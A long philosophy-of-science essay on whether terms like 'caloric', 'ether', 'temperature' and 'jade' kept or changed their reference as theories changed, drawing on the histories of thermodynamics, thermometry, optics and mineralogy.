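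The speed of sound was one of its best results. Newton had assumed that air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave squeezes it, so that reducing its volume by 1 per cent raises its pressure by 1 per cent. From this he calculated a speed of 979 feet per second, although measurements gave about 1,142. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the discrepancy by saying that sound compresses air too quickly for heat to escape. Some latent caloric becomes sensible, and the warmer air pushes back harder. The measured speed requires the pressure to rise by 1.41 per cent instead of 1, which changes Newton's formula to

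v = √(γp/ρ), with γ = 1.41,

where p is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. For air at freezing point, Newton's formula gives 280 metres per second and Laplace's gives 332. The modern measurement is 331.

This carries weight because the speed of sound is not the only evidence for 1.41. In 1816 Laplace announced a proof that γ is also the ratio of air's specific heat (the heat that warms a fixed amount by one degree) at constant pressure to its specific heat at constant volume. Other physicists then measured γ by compressing or expanding air in a vessel. In 1822 Gay-Lussac and Welter got 1.375, which gives a speed of sound of 328 metres per second.

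Another apparent success of the caloric theory was an accident. Laplace concluded from the theory that the specific heat of air falls as the pressure rises. Delaroche and Bérard had measured 0.267 calories per gram at a pressure of 740 millimetres of mercury. From that value, Laplace's formula gives 0.245 at 1,000 millimetres, exactly what they had measured. Some forty years later Henri Victor Regnault showed that the specific heat hardly depends on pressure, so the measurement that Laplace's formula matched was wrong.

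### Heat, energy or entropy

Modern physics has three quantities that could take caloric's place. *Heat transferred* is the energy that passes from a hotter body to a colder one because of their difference in temperature. A body's *internal energy* is the total energy of its molecules' motions and of the forces between them. *Entropy* is harder to describe, but in an ideal process that could be run backwards, the change in a body's entropy is the heat it receives divided by its absolute temperature (measured from −273 °C).

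Each quantity obeys some of caloric's laws and breaks others:

| Law of caloric | Heat transferred | Internal energy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When hot and cold water mix, the cold gains what the hot loses | kept | kept | broken: the cold gains more |
| A body in a given state contains a definite amount | broken | kept | kept |
| A gas that expands at constant temperature takes some in | kept | broken for an ideal gas | kept |
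| A quick compression leaves the amount in a gas unchanged | broken: there is no such amount | broken: it rises | kept, if nothing is lost to friction |
| In an ideal engine, the condenser receives all that leaves the boiler | broken | broken | kept |
| Friction only releases what was already there | broken | broken | broken |

Callendar argued for entropy, and his main evidence was the work of the French engineer Sadi Carnot. In 1824 Carnot compared a heat engine to a water wheel. Caloric does work by falling from a high temperature to a low one, just as water does by falling from a height, and none of it disappears on the way. For a quantity of caloric Q that falls from temperature T to T₀, the work is

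W = AQ(T − T₀),

where A is a constant that depends only on the units. Heat measured as energy does not behave like this. An ideal engine that takes in 1,000 joules at 400 degrees absolute and rejects heat at 300 degrees does 250 joules of work and passes on only 750. But 1,000/400 and 750/300 are both 2.5. So 2.5 units of entropy fall through 100 degrees and do 250 joules of work, as Carnot's formula requires with A = 1. Callendar concluded that when Rudolf Clausius introduced the word "entropy" in 1865, he was renaming caloric.

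One test of how to read "caloric" is the heat that a gram of saturated steam, which is just on the point of condensing, needs to become one degree hotter while staying saturated. If "caloric" means "heat" and the amount in a body depends only on the body's state, the answer is the specific heat of water plus the change in latent heat per degree, which is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 calories at 100 °C. Clausius found that the right answer is about −1.15, so the steam has to lose heat, and he took this to be inconsistent with the caloric theory. Callendar showed that the law that caloric depends only on state gives −1.15 if one reads "caloric" as "entropy" and converts the result back into heat.

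Entropy is a poor match for caloric in the simplest experiments, however. Suppose steam condenses at 100 °C on one side of a metal partition and ice melts at 0 °C on the other. By Callendar's figures, each gram of steam gives up 6 units of entropy and the ice gains about 8.2. He therefore had to replace the law that caloric is conserved with the law that its total never decreases. He said the caloric theory's only defect was the tacit assumption that calorimeters measure caloric. But people used calorimeters to measure caloric. In the 1780s Lavoisier and Laplace weighed the ice that a hot body melted, a method that measures heat transferred.

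Which candidate needs the fewest exceptions depends on the experiment. "Caloric is heat" is the simplest mapping for calorimeters, while "caloric is entropy" is the simplest for sound and ideal engines. A mapping that covers both has to switch between them according to the apparatus, so it is longer than either. Field's treatment of "mass" fits this case fairly well. "Hot iron gives caloric to cold water" is true whether "caloric" refers to heat, energy or entropy. "The condenser receives all the caloric that leaves the boiler" is true only if it refers to entropy, so by Field's rule the sentence is neither true nor false.

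### Whether the fluid mattered

Lavoisier described the caloric fluid as a real thing, whereas Callendar called it mainly a picturesque analogy. Stanford quotes Lavoisier as saying that it is difficult to conceive of the phenomena without "a real, material substance" that gets between the molecules of bodies and pushes them apart. Heat, energy and entropy are not substances and do not push anything apart. Lavoisier did add "whatever it is", which suggests that he was prepared to be wrong about the details, though probably not about the fluid's existence.

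Psillos has argued that the caloric theory's successes did not depend on the fluid. If he is right, realists can keep the laws of heat that survived and treat the fluid as inessential. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to those successes, so caloric still supports Laudan's argument. He adds that even the parts of a theory that scientists preserve may not be true.

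The speed of sound shows why they can disagree about the same history. Callendar notes that Laplace's result about the two specific heats follows from definitions, whatever heat may be. Caloric was therefore dispensable in the sense that a later physicist can derive the speed of sound without it, but it does not follow that Laplace could have. In 1816 nobody had an explanation of the speed of sound in terms of molecular motion, and the idea of latent caloric gave Laplace a reason to expect air to warm up when compressed. Chang's approach is more useful for finding out what "caloric" meant to him. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, thinks that basic standards of historical adequacy are robust enough to adjudicate this dispute.

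Stanford objects that if leading scientists misjudge which of their beliefs their successes depend on, we have little reason to trust our own judgement about current theories. Lavoisier thought that hardly anything except a fluid could do what caloric did, and he was wrong. Stanford's similar example from biology is August Weismann, who insisted in 1892 that the cells of a body could differ only if each kind received different hereditary material. Nearly all of them carry the same genes.

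### Fresnel's equations in Maxwell's theory

According to Votsis (2024), in *Taking up space*, Fresnel's ether was a material medium whose vibrations run across the direction in which the light travels. This explained polarised light, in which the vibrations keep to one direction. In the 1820s Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. If a ray arrives at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at an angle r, the reflected vibration, as a fraction of the incoming one and ignoring signs, is

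- sin(i − r)/sin(i + r) for vibrations parallel to the surface;
- tan(i − r)/tan(i + r) for vibrations in the plane that contains the two rays.

For ordinary glass and an angle of 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the fractions are 0.30 and 0.09. Brightness is proportional to the square of the vibration's amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of light that vibrates parallel to its surface and less than 1 per cent of the other kind. When i and r add up to 90 degrees, the second fraction is zero, so the glass reflects only light that vibrates parallel to its surface. Polarising sunglasses reduce glare by blocking this light.

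Fresnel took these fractions to compare movements of the ether. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of the 1860s yields the same equations, but in it the quantity that vibrates is the strength of an electric field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Worrall used this example, in which physicists kept the equations but gave up the ether, to argue for structural realism.

We cannot determine what "movement of the ether" referred to from the equations alone. In the 1830s the Irish mathematician James MacCullagh also derived laws of reflection from an ether, but its vibrations were at right angles to Fresnel's. Both men were trying to describe the medium of light, but the best counterpart of its motion in Maxwell's theory is the electric field for Fresnel and the magnetic field for MacCullagh.

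### Whether "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field

Replacing "ether" with "electromagnetic field" is about as short as a mapping can be, and it needs no exceptions for reflection, refraction or interference. In 1982 Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg defended this mapping as an account of what "ether" had meant. They proposed that realists could let a term's causal role determine its reference. On this view, the field does what physicists had thought the ether did, so "ether" had referred to the field "all along", and Laudan could no longer count it as a term that referred to nothing.

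Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, replied that reference becomes trivial if a shared causal role is enough for it. Aristotle explained why heavy bodies fall by their natural place, Descartes by whirlpools of fine matter, and Newton by gravitational attraction. By that standard, Aristotle and Descartes would both have been referring to gravitational attraction. Laudan thought that all three were talking about "the cause of fall" only in the sense that they wanted to explain the same thing. He also thought the defence deprived realists of what they wanted from reference, because if "ether" referred although nothing resembles the ether, then knowing that a term refers tells us very little about the world.

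His example works less well against the ether than against whirlpools, because the ether and the field share more than the phenomena they explain. Both carry transverse waves at the same finite speed, and both hold light's energy as it travels from the Sun to the Earth. Psillos's account requires a referent to satisfy a core causal description, in which he included such features but not the ether's material make-up. On that account, "ether" refers to the field, while "phlogiston" still refers to nothing.

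Steven French objected that the ether's mechanical nature and molecular constitution were among its essential properties. Rivat agrees, saying that if we delete those properties, we are left with a small cluster of features that very different things, such as a background space-time containing photons, might share.

Maxwell's own words support French. In a passage Stanford quotes from the end of the *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism*, Maxwell argues that energy passing from one body to another must exist in some "medium or substance". He therefore thought only something material could play the ether's causal role. Votsis also finds a mechanical role among the ideas about the ether that recur from Aristotle to Newton. This is good evidence that Maxwell believed the ether was material, but weaker evidence that he would have refused to call anything else "ether". Votsis himself regards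 the ether as a placeholder for an unknown cause, and people who use a word that way expect to revise what they say about the cause.

Later corrections are more informative. By about 1900 Lorentz had removed nearly every mechanical property of the ether except its immobility, but he still called it the ether. Einstein declared it superfluous in 1905, and Torretti (2007), in *Getting rid of the Ether*, examines why it had survived until then. But in 1920 Einstein said that one could call the space-time of general relativity an ether, as long as one didn't think of it as having parts that could be followed through time. So at least some physicists were willing to keep the word without the mechanism, which is evidence against French and Rivat's view.

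It does not help Hardin and Rosenberg, because neither Lorentz nor Einstein used "ether" for the electromagnetic field. Lorentz had a separate word for the field, which he regarded as a state of the ether, roughly as a wave is a state of the sea. If we translate "ether" as "electromagnetic field", we have him saying that the field is a state of itself. The shortest mapping works well for calculating reflections, but it misrepresents Lorentz's view.

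### Why physicists kept "atom" and dropped "caloric" and "ether"

Laudan notes that Putnam counted Dalton's "atom" as a referring term and "ether" as an empty one. Putnam's test was whether anything approximately fits the description, but Dalton's description was wrong too, since atoms have parts. This raises the suspicion that philosophers count a term as referring just because scientists still use it. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns against doing so. He argues that keeping a word can hide a radical change of theory, just as dropping one can hide continuity. He asks what we would now say about caloric and the ether if physicists had kept both words.

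Callendar had already described how this might have happened to caloric. Carnot's formula for work requires that the specific heat of a gas not depend on its pressure. Delaroche and Bérard's faulty measurement implied that it did, so Carnot did not pursue the formula. Callendar thought that with better data Carnot could have noticed that calorimeters do not measure caloric, and that later physicists would then not have needed to rebuild the whole theory of heat. In that case, students today might learn that caloric increases in every irreversible process, and that Lavoisier was the first to name it but wrongly thought it was a fluid.

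The history of "electricity" shows that a term can keep its reference after the theory behind it fails. Eighteenth-century physicists thought of electricity as a fluid that collects on the surfaces of bodies. Later physicists completely revised that theory, but they still say that charge flows in a current. Nobody concludes from the failure of the fluid theory that "electricity" referred to nothing.

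Habit is only part of the explanation. Chemists who counted atoms by unrelated methods kept arriving at the same things, so the word "atom" remained useful after its definition failed. Calorimeters and ideal engines pick out different quantities, so physicists who kept "caloric" would have had to choose between them. Physicists already had a word for the electromagnetic field, and the ether's main remaining role was to be the thing that is absolutely at rest, which relativity does not need. In 1951 Edmund Whittaker, a mathematician who wrote a history of the ether, still suggested reviving the word for the vacuum of quantum theory, because "vacuum" seemed a poor name for something with so many properties, but most physicists went on saying "vacuum".

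## Temperature beyond the range where thermometers agree

Physicists abandoned the caloric theory of heat but kept the word "temperature" and the same thermometers. Those thermometers agree closely only over a limited range. Outside that range, people had to decide what "temperature" should mean for furnaces, for frozen mercury, and eventually for systems first produced in the 1950s.

### Two fixed points

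To make a thermometer, one marks the height of the liquid in melting ice and in boiling water, and divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal degrees. Any two thermometers made this way agree at 0 and 100. They agree elsewhere only if their liquids expand in step. Chang tells the history in a 2004 book, and lecture notes on it, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
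|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out whether mercury expands evenly, one would have to know the true temperatures already, and people learned temperatures from thermometers.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should end up halfway between the two temperatures. On his scale water boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. Mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and De Luc concluded that mercury was the best.

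De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. Followers of the caloric theory doubted this, but they disagreed about how to correct it. Dalton argued in 1808 that water shrinks when hot and cold portions mix, which reduces its capacity for caloric, so the mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy had argued in 1803 that they were cooler, because more caloric becomes latent at low temperatures. The heat needed per degree varies by only about 1 per cent between freezing and boiling, but establishing that requires a trustworthy thermometer.

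### Regnault's test

In the 1840s Regnault asked a more modest question. If a type of thermometer measures something real, two thermometers of that type should give the same reading in the same circumstances. He compared mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 250 | 253.0 | 250.1 |
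| 300 | 305.7 | 301.1 |
| 350 | 360.5 | 354.0 |

The two mercury thermometers disagreed by 6.5 degrees at the top of the table. Two air thermometers filled to different densities never disagreed by more than 0.3 degrees, up to about 340 degrees. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault had shown only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct.

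Chang admires the test because it needs no theory of heat, only the assumption that a real property has one value in a given situation. But the test cannot guarantee that exactly one type of thermometer will pass. A thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas read 317.7 when the air thermometer read 320.7. If thermometers of that gas had agreed with one another as well as air thermometers did, both types would have passed despite differing by 3 degrees.

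### Frozen mercury and Wedgwood's clay

Johann Gmelin, who explored Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120°F (−84°C). He trusted his thermometer because it was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". But the mercury had frozen, and mercury contracts sharply when it freezes. In the winter of 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins, at Fort Albany in Canada, placed a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury, so that the mercury outside froze first. He found a freezing point of −40°F (−40°C). This still assumed that mercury contracts evenly down to its freezing point. In 1837 Claude Pouillet got −40.5°C with a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a heated or cooled junction of two metals. He had checked it against an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers agreed with it to within half a degree.

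At the other end of the scale, mercury boils at about 357°C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of kilns, and noticed that clay shrinks as it bakes. Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) describes his method. He moulded pieces of clay to fit the widest part of a tapering brass gauge, fired them, and read off how far along the gauge they then fitted. To convert the result into Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver as a bridge between mercury and clay. He put his zero at 1,077°F and made each of his degrees equal to 130 of Fahrenheit's. Cast iron melted at 130 on his scale, which gives

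1,077 + 130 × 130 = 17,977°F.

The notes on the next chapter of Chang's book, also titled NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, set his figures beside the modern ones:

| Melting point (°F) | Wedgwood | Modern value |
|---|---|---|
| silver | 4,717 | 1,763 |
| copper | 4,587 | 1,984 |
| gold | 5,237 | about 1,947 |
| cast iron | 17,977 | 2,100–2,190 |

Wedgwood's critics tried measuring high temperatures with platinum rods, air thermometers, melting ice and rates of cooling. Most of these methods put the melting point of gold between about 1,800 and 2,600°F. Chang argues that each method was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's clay, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. Wedgwood's figures also put copper's melting point below silver's, an error anyone could have found without a thermometer by slowly heating both metals in one furnace and seeing the silver melt first.

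The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it. If so, Wedgwood's "temperature" was a new concept, and he could not have been wrong about it. Chang replies that Wedgwood would then have had no reason to convert his degrees into Fahrenheit's. Wedgwood and his readers already thought that a kiln had a temperature in the same sense as a bath, though they had no good way to measure a kiln's temperature.

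Chang proposes two conditions for extending a measured concept into a new range. *Overlap* requires the new standard to agree with the old one wherever both work. *Conformity* requires the new standard to be consistent with whatever the concept already meant in the new range. In kilns, temperature meant little more than an order of hotter and colder, and many different scales could therefore satisfy both conditions.

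### Kelvin's two scales

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Carnot had shown that the efficiency of an ideal engine, meaning the share of the heat it takes in that it turns into work, depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. For a very small difference in temperature dT,

efficiency = C(T) dT,

where the function C is the same whether the engine contains steam, air or anything else. The form of C depends on how one numbers temperatures, so one can choose C first and let it determine the numbers.

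Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, explains that Thomson made two choices of C. In 1848 he chose the simplest possibility, a constant C, so that a given amount of heat falling through one degree does the same work anywhere on the scale. In 1854, working with Joule, he chose C = 1/T. This gives the definition that Feyerabend discussed, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Physicists kept this definition, and the kelvin is its unit.

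Temperature on the first scale rises as the logarithm of temperature on the second. If we make both scales read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, they compare as follows:

| 1854 scale | 1848 scale |
|---|---|
| −273.15 | minus infinity |
| −100 | −146 |
| 50 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 493 |

Between the freezing and boiling points of water, Thomson's 1848 scale and the air-thermometer scale never differ by as much as 4 degrees, which is less than the difference between mercury and alcohol thermometers. Toward absolute zero, the difference grows without limit. Thomson knew this, and *The third law of thermodynamics or an absolute definition for Entropy* (2019) quotes his note that "infinite cold" must correspond to a finite number of degrees on the air thermometer.

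The 1854 scale gives simple laws. An ideal engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it out at T₂ has an efficiency of (T₁ − T₂)/T₁. The pressure of an ideal gas times its volume is proportional to T, and dividing heat by T gives the change in entropy. On a mercury scale, each of these laws would need a correction for the way mercury and its glass expand. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) treats the choice of the 1854 scale as obvious because it makes the theory more elegant. But the 1848 scale is simple in another way, because an ideal engine's efficiency depends only on the difference between the two temperatures. An ideal engine that runs from 100 to 90 on that scale is exactly as efficient as one that runs from 20 to 10.

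So economy did not clearly favour either scale. According to Norsen, Thomson changed his mind because the first scale diverged pointlessly from the gas scale people already used, while the second nearly coincided with it. Chua (2023) reports in *T Falls Apart* that at 1,000°C, air thermometers depart from the ideal-gas scale by only about 0.6 or 1.2 degrees, depending on whether one keeps the volume or the pressure of the air constant.

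### What earlier speakers had settled

Earlier speakers had already settled which of two bodies counts as hotter, and they trusted thermometers over their senses. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. Norsen thinks it obvious that Joseph Black in the mid-eighteenth century and Max Planck in the early twentieth meant the same thing by "temperature". Supporters and opponents of caloric disagreed about what heat was, but they agreed about a given body's temperature and how to measure it. Even Laplace, who in 1821 took temperature to be the density of free caloric in space, read the same thermometers as everyone else. Norsen also has a good reply to Feyerabend, who thought the kinetic theory had changed the concept. Norsen argues that anyone who says heat can occasionally flow from a colder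 body to a hotter one is using "colder" and "hotter" in the old sense.

This evidence is much weaker for the size of a degree. Norsen himself argues that before the kinetic theory a thermometer only ranked bodies by how hot they were, so calling one temperature twice another involved an arbitrary convention. If he is right, nothing in eighteenth-century usage determined whether a kiln was at 1,000 degrees or 493, because both of Thomson's scales give the same ranking. Thomson found what earlier speakers meant by "hotter", but he chose among several ways of numbering it that they had left open. *History of ‘temperature’* supports this reading, since it describes a concept that evolved through four stages, each with a more sophisticated type of measurement.

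Nineteenth-century physicists had also not settled which things have a temperature. Pouillet estimated the temperature of empty space at −238°F, and Joseph Fourier at −58°F. A reference work of 1892, which Norsen quotes, called the phrase "temperature of space" meaningless because only matter has a temperature. Within a few years Planck was assigning temperatures to radiation. Norsen regards this as the discovery of further things that had the property all along, not as a change in what the word applies to. He may be right, since a thermometer in an evacuated box does come to a steady reading. But the 1892 entry considers the case of empty space and rejects applying the word to it, which is some evidence that usage was undecided at the time.

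### Temperatures below absolute zero

Planck could extend the word to radiation because physicists had by then connected temperature with counting. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula gives the entropy of a body as

S = k ln W,

where W is the number of microscopic arrangements open to it and k is a constant. Temperature then follows from how much entropy the body gains when one adds a little energy:

1/T = dS/dE.

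For an ordinary gas, this agrees with Kelvin's definition. Adding energy to a gas always increases the number of arrangements, so T is always positive. Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature* (2021) that adding energy to a system may not increase this number if each part can hold only a limited amount of energy.

Take ten tiny magnets, or spins, each of which can be in a lower state or in an upper state with an extra energy ε. There is one way for all of them to be in the lower state, 252 ways for five to be in the upper state, 120 ways for seven and 45 ways for eight. Once more than half are in the upper state, adding energy reduces the number of arrangements, so dS/dE is negative and T is too. For a large number of spins N with n in the upper state, the entropy formula in *Física Estadística* (2024) leads to

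T = ε / (k ln((N − n)/n)).

T is 0.91 ε/k when a quarter of the spins are in the upper state, infinite when half are, and −0.91 ε/k when three quarters are.

These negative temperatures are hotter than any positive one. The spins gain entropy by losing energy, and an ordinary body gains entropy by receiving it, so heat flows from the spins to the body. The order looks odd only because physicists number temperatures by T. If they used −1/T instead, hotter bodies would always have higher numbers, with ordinary bodies below zero and the spins above it.

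Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a state of negative temperature with nuclear spins in 1951. Physics World's *‘Negative temperature’ thermodynamics is observed in a photon gas* (2023) reports that researchers in Germany and the United States made gases of light at negative temperatures expand and contract. *Negative absolute temperature attractor in a dense photon gas* (2025) describes how light in an optical fibre passes from positive to negative temperature by itself when its power increases.

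Earlier usage conflicts on these cases. Physicists first inferred an absolute zero by calculating the temperature at which the volume of a gas would shrink to nothing. *Does classical thermodynamics need a third law?* (2026) observes that a gas cannot have a negative volume. On that understanding, nothing could be below absolute zero. But people had also always used "hotter" for whatever gives up heat to something else, and the spins give up heat in this way.

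### The dispute over entropy

Dunkel and Hilbert (2013) argued in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* that negative temperatures result from using the wrong entropy. The paper started a long argument when it appeared in *Nature Physics* in 2014. Boltzmann's formula, as physicists usually apply it, counts the arrangements at a given energy. J. W. Gibbs had also considered counting the arrangements at that energy *or below*. For ten spins, this count is 968 when seven are in the upper state and 1,013 when eight are. The count can never fall as energy rises, so the Gibbs temperature is never negative.

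For most large systems the choice makes no practical difference. An ideal gas of N atoms has energy

E = (3N/2 − 1) kT by Boltzmann's count, and E = (3N/2) kT by Gibbs's.

In a litre of helium the two temperatures differ by less than one part in 10²². For a single atom they differ by a factor of three. For 100 spins, if we calculate each temperature from the effect of moving one more spin to the upper state, the results in units of ε/k are:

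| Spins in the upper state | Boltzmann temperature | Gibbs temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 60 | −2.4 | 139 |
| 75 | −0.90 | about 16 million |

Dunkel and Hilbert mainly argue that only Gibbs's entropy fits the equations of thermodynamics exactly. One of their examples is a single quantum particle in a one-dimensional box of length L. Its energy E falls as the box gets longer, so it pushes outwards on the walls with a force of 2E/L. Gibbs's entropy yields that value, but Boltzmann's yields −2E/L, which would mean the particle pulls the walls inwards. This is a serious objection to using Boltzmann's count for very small systems.

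The critics' best argument is that heat can flow from cold to hot if temperature is defined by Gibbs's entropy, and *In defence of negative temperature* (2015) cites a proof of this. Suppose we connect our 100 spins, 75 of them in the upper state, to 10,000 more, 6,000 of them in the upper state. Energy passes from the small group to the large one until both have about 60 per cent in the upper state. The small group was hotter by Boltzmann's definition, because negative temperatures nearer zero are hotter. But the large group was hotter by an enormous factor under Gibbs's definition, which means that heat flowed from cold to hot. *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) proves that for very large systems the Gibbs temperature is infinite wherever Boltzmann's is negative, so it cannot distinguish between such systems.

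Physicists have not formally settled the dispute, but most work on negative temperatures now uses Boltzmann's entropy. Baldovin and colleagues prefer it because bodies in contact reach equilibrium when their Boltzmann temperatures are equal. Corichi (2025), in *An Extended Second Law of Thermodynamics*, adopts it but notes that other definitions are possible, and *Work extraction from a single negative-temperature bath* (2026) also arrives at the Boltzmann temperature. Outside this work, *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses Gibbs's entropy because it obeys a form of the second law that the paper's argument requires.

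The history of thermometry supports Boltzmann's side for large systems. A thermometer works by exchanging heat with a body until the exchange stops, so a quantity that does not predict the direction of heat flow is unlikely to be what thermometer users meant by "temperature". The history supports neither side for one particle in a box, because nobody had ever tried to measure the temperature of such a system.

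Redefining the kelvin in 2019 did not resolve the dispute either. Metrologists, the scientists who maintain units of measurement, stopped defining it by a property of water and fixed k at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. But k multiplies the logarithm in both entropies, and the dispute is about which arrangements to count inside the logarithm. NPL's *Kelvin redefinition is powering the future of temperature science* describes a collection of papers on the progress since the redefinition.

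### Agreement inside a range and choice outside it

Norton saw no other quantity similar to temperature that could serve equally well. That is true of a bath or a boiler, but not of a small group of spins. If two rules give the same values throughout a range, as the counterparts in Schurz's theorem do, nothing speakers did within that range gives us a reason to choose one over the other. We can still choose the shorter rule, but that adds a preference for short rules that earlier speakers may not have shared. We must also first decide which laws the rule should shorten, as Thomson's two scales show.

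Chua describes an extension for which even this preference gives no clear result. For a body at rest, ideal engines, thermometers, molecular speeds and the colour of radiation all indicate the same temperature. If a kettle of water boiling at 373 kelvin flies past at 60 per cent of the speed of light, one way of extending Carnot's engine to moving bodies gives it a temperature of 298 kelvin, and another gives 466. A thermometer that travels with the kettle still reads 373. The temperature indicated by the kettle's radiation varies with direction. Each choice of formula keeps some classical laws simple and complicates or breaks others. Chua suggests that we could either stop speaking of the temperature of moving bodies or accept several equally good concepts of it.

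## Jade, whales and Pluto as cases of decision

Thomson had to choose between ways of numbering temperature that earlier speakers had left open. People can face the same sort of choice with names of kinds. They may find that the samples they have always called by one word belong to two kinds, or they may meet something that has only half the features they associate with the word. They have to decide whether the word applies if past usage doesn't already settle the question; otherwise they only have to find out.

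Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that scientists often have to decide what a term refers to. He thinks biologists made "whales are mammals, not fish" true by stipulation. The word "fish" had been vague about whether it covered whales, and biologists made it more precise. According to the usual causal theory, biologists instead discovered that whales are not fish, and earlier speakers who called them fish were wrong.

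LaPorte still accepts a causal theory. When Henry Fairfield Osborn introduced the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, he gave it to the *species* of a certain fossil, which keeps it from applying to dinosaurs in general. But even with such a restriction, samples often leave several candidates for what a name refers to. LaPorte thinks a theory of reference should then describe the indeterminacy that exists in the language rather than try to remove it.

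The facts limit what anyone can decide. In a review also called *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Neil Levy explains that on LaPorte's view, biologists could have counted whales as fish, but could not rightly have counted them as rodents or primates.

### Two stones called jade

Jade is LaPorte's most interesting example. The word now covers two rocks, which Barnes (2018), in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, compares:

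| | Nephrite | Jadeite jade |
|---|---|---|
| Main mineral | tremolite or actinolite | jadeite |
| Formula of the mineral | Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂ | NaAlSi₂O₆ |
| Texture | matted fibres | usually blocky crystals |
| Density (g/cm³) | 2.9–3.01 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 6–6.5 | 6–7 |

Neither rock chips easily, so carvers have to grind both into shape, which takes a long time and makes the carvings expensive.

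The French chemist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846. In 1860 British and French troops looted the Summer Palace in Beijing, and many of its jades reached Europe. Damour found that the bright green ones had a different composition, and in 1863 he named their mineral jadeite.

Putnam thought that Chinese speakers had always applied their word for jade to both minerals without noticing a difference, so both were among the original samples and the word referred to both. He contrasted this with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. Nobody on Earth had XYZ among their samples when they named water, so XYZ is not water.

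LaPorte replies that Putnam had the history wrong. According to Levy's summary, the Chinese word for jade referred only to nephrite for thousands of years. When jadeite arrived, craftsmen saw immediately that it was a different stone, but after a period of debate people called it jade anyway. This is like receiving a shipment of XYZ and agreeing to call it water. LaPorte concludes that neither decision would have been a mistake.

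Other sources support part of this history. *Burmese Jade* reports that "jade" in China was generally nephrite until at least the thirteenth century, and Barnes dates commercial imports of jadeite from Burma to after 1784. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* (Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues, 2012) says that the Chinese knew the Burmese stone was different and named its vivid green variety *feicui*, after the kingfisher.

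Levy thinks that this last fact may count against LaPorte. We sometimes call koalas "bears", but that doesn't show that they are bears. If Chinese speakers regularly distinguished the two stones, they may have used "jade" just as loosely for the new one. But nobody regards the koala as the finest kind of bear, whereas Hughes and colleagues report that most Chinese enthusiasts now judge all jades by the green of the best jadeite.

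A more serious difficulty is that the Chinese word *yu* may never have named a single mineral. Barnes says that it traditionally meant "beautiful stones" fit for ornaments and ritual objects. The geologist Wen Guang thought that it had originally meant only tremolite and that people had broadened it until it was meaningless. He and Jing Zhichun analysed 268 Neolithic pieces that archaeologists had reported as *yu*. Only 204 were nephrite, and the rest included 21 other rocks and minerals. This is weak evidence about ancient usage, because modern excavators had applied the label. The early lexicographer Xu Shen provides better evidence, listing the five virtues of jade as its lustre, sound, hardness, smoothness and translucence. Good jadeite could have all five. If *yu* meant any stone with these qualities, calling jadeite *yu* required no decision.

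### The European names

The European word has a different history, which Hughes and colleagues take partly from the philosopher Ian Hacking. In the sixteenth century the Spanish found people in Central America treating pains in the side with a green stone. They called it *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the flank", which became *lapis nephriticus*, "kidney stone", in Latin. The American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name* says that Europeans later forgot the stone but kept the name, and applied it to carvings from China. The museum credits the geologist A. G. Werner with naming the Chinese material nephrite in 1780. Hacking traces the name to the Swede Axel von Cronstedt in 1758, and says a translation brought it into German in 1780.

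The American stone was jadeite. If the first samples had fixed the reference permanently, "jade" would mean only jadeite in English, while *yu* would mean only nephrite in Chinese (assuming that it named a mineral at all). "Nephrite" changed reference even more, since it comes from the Latin name for the American stone but now refers to the other mineral.

None of these authors ranks the mappings by length, but "jade is nephrite" and "jade is jadeite" are both shorter than "jade is nephrite or jadeite". The first mapping covers nearly all the jade that Chinese carvers valued most before the eighteenth century, yet speakers of both languages ended up with the longest one.

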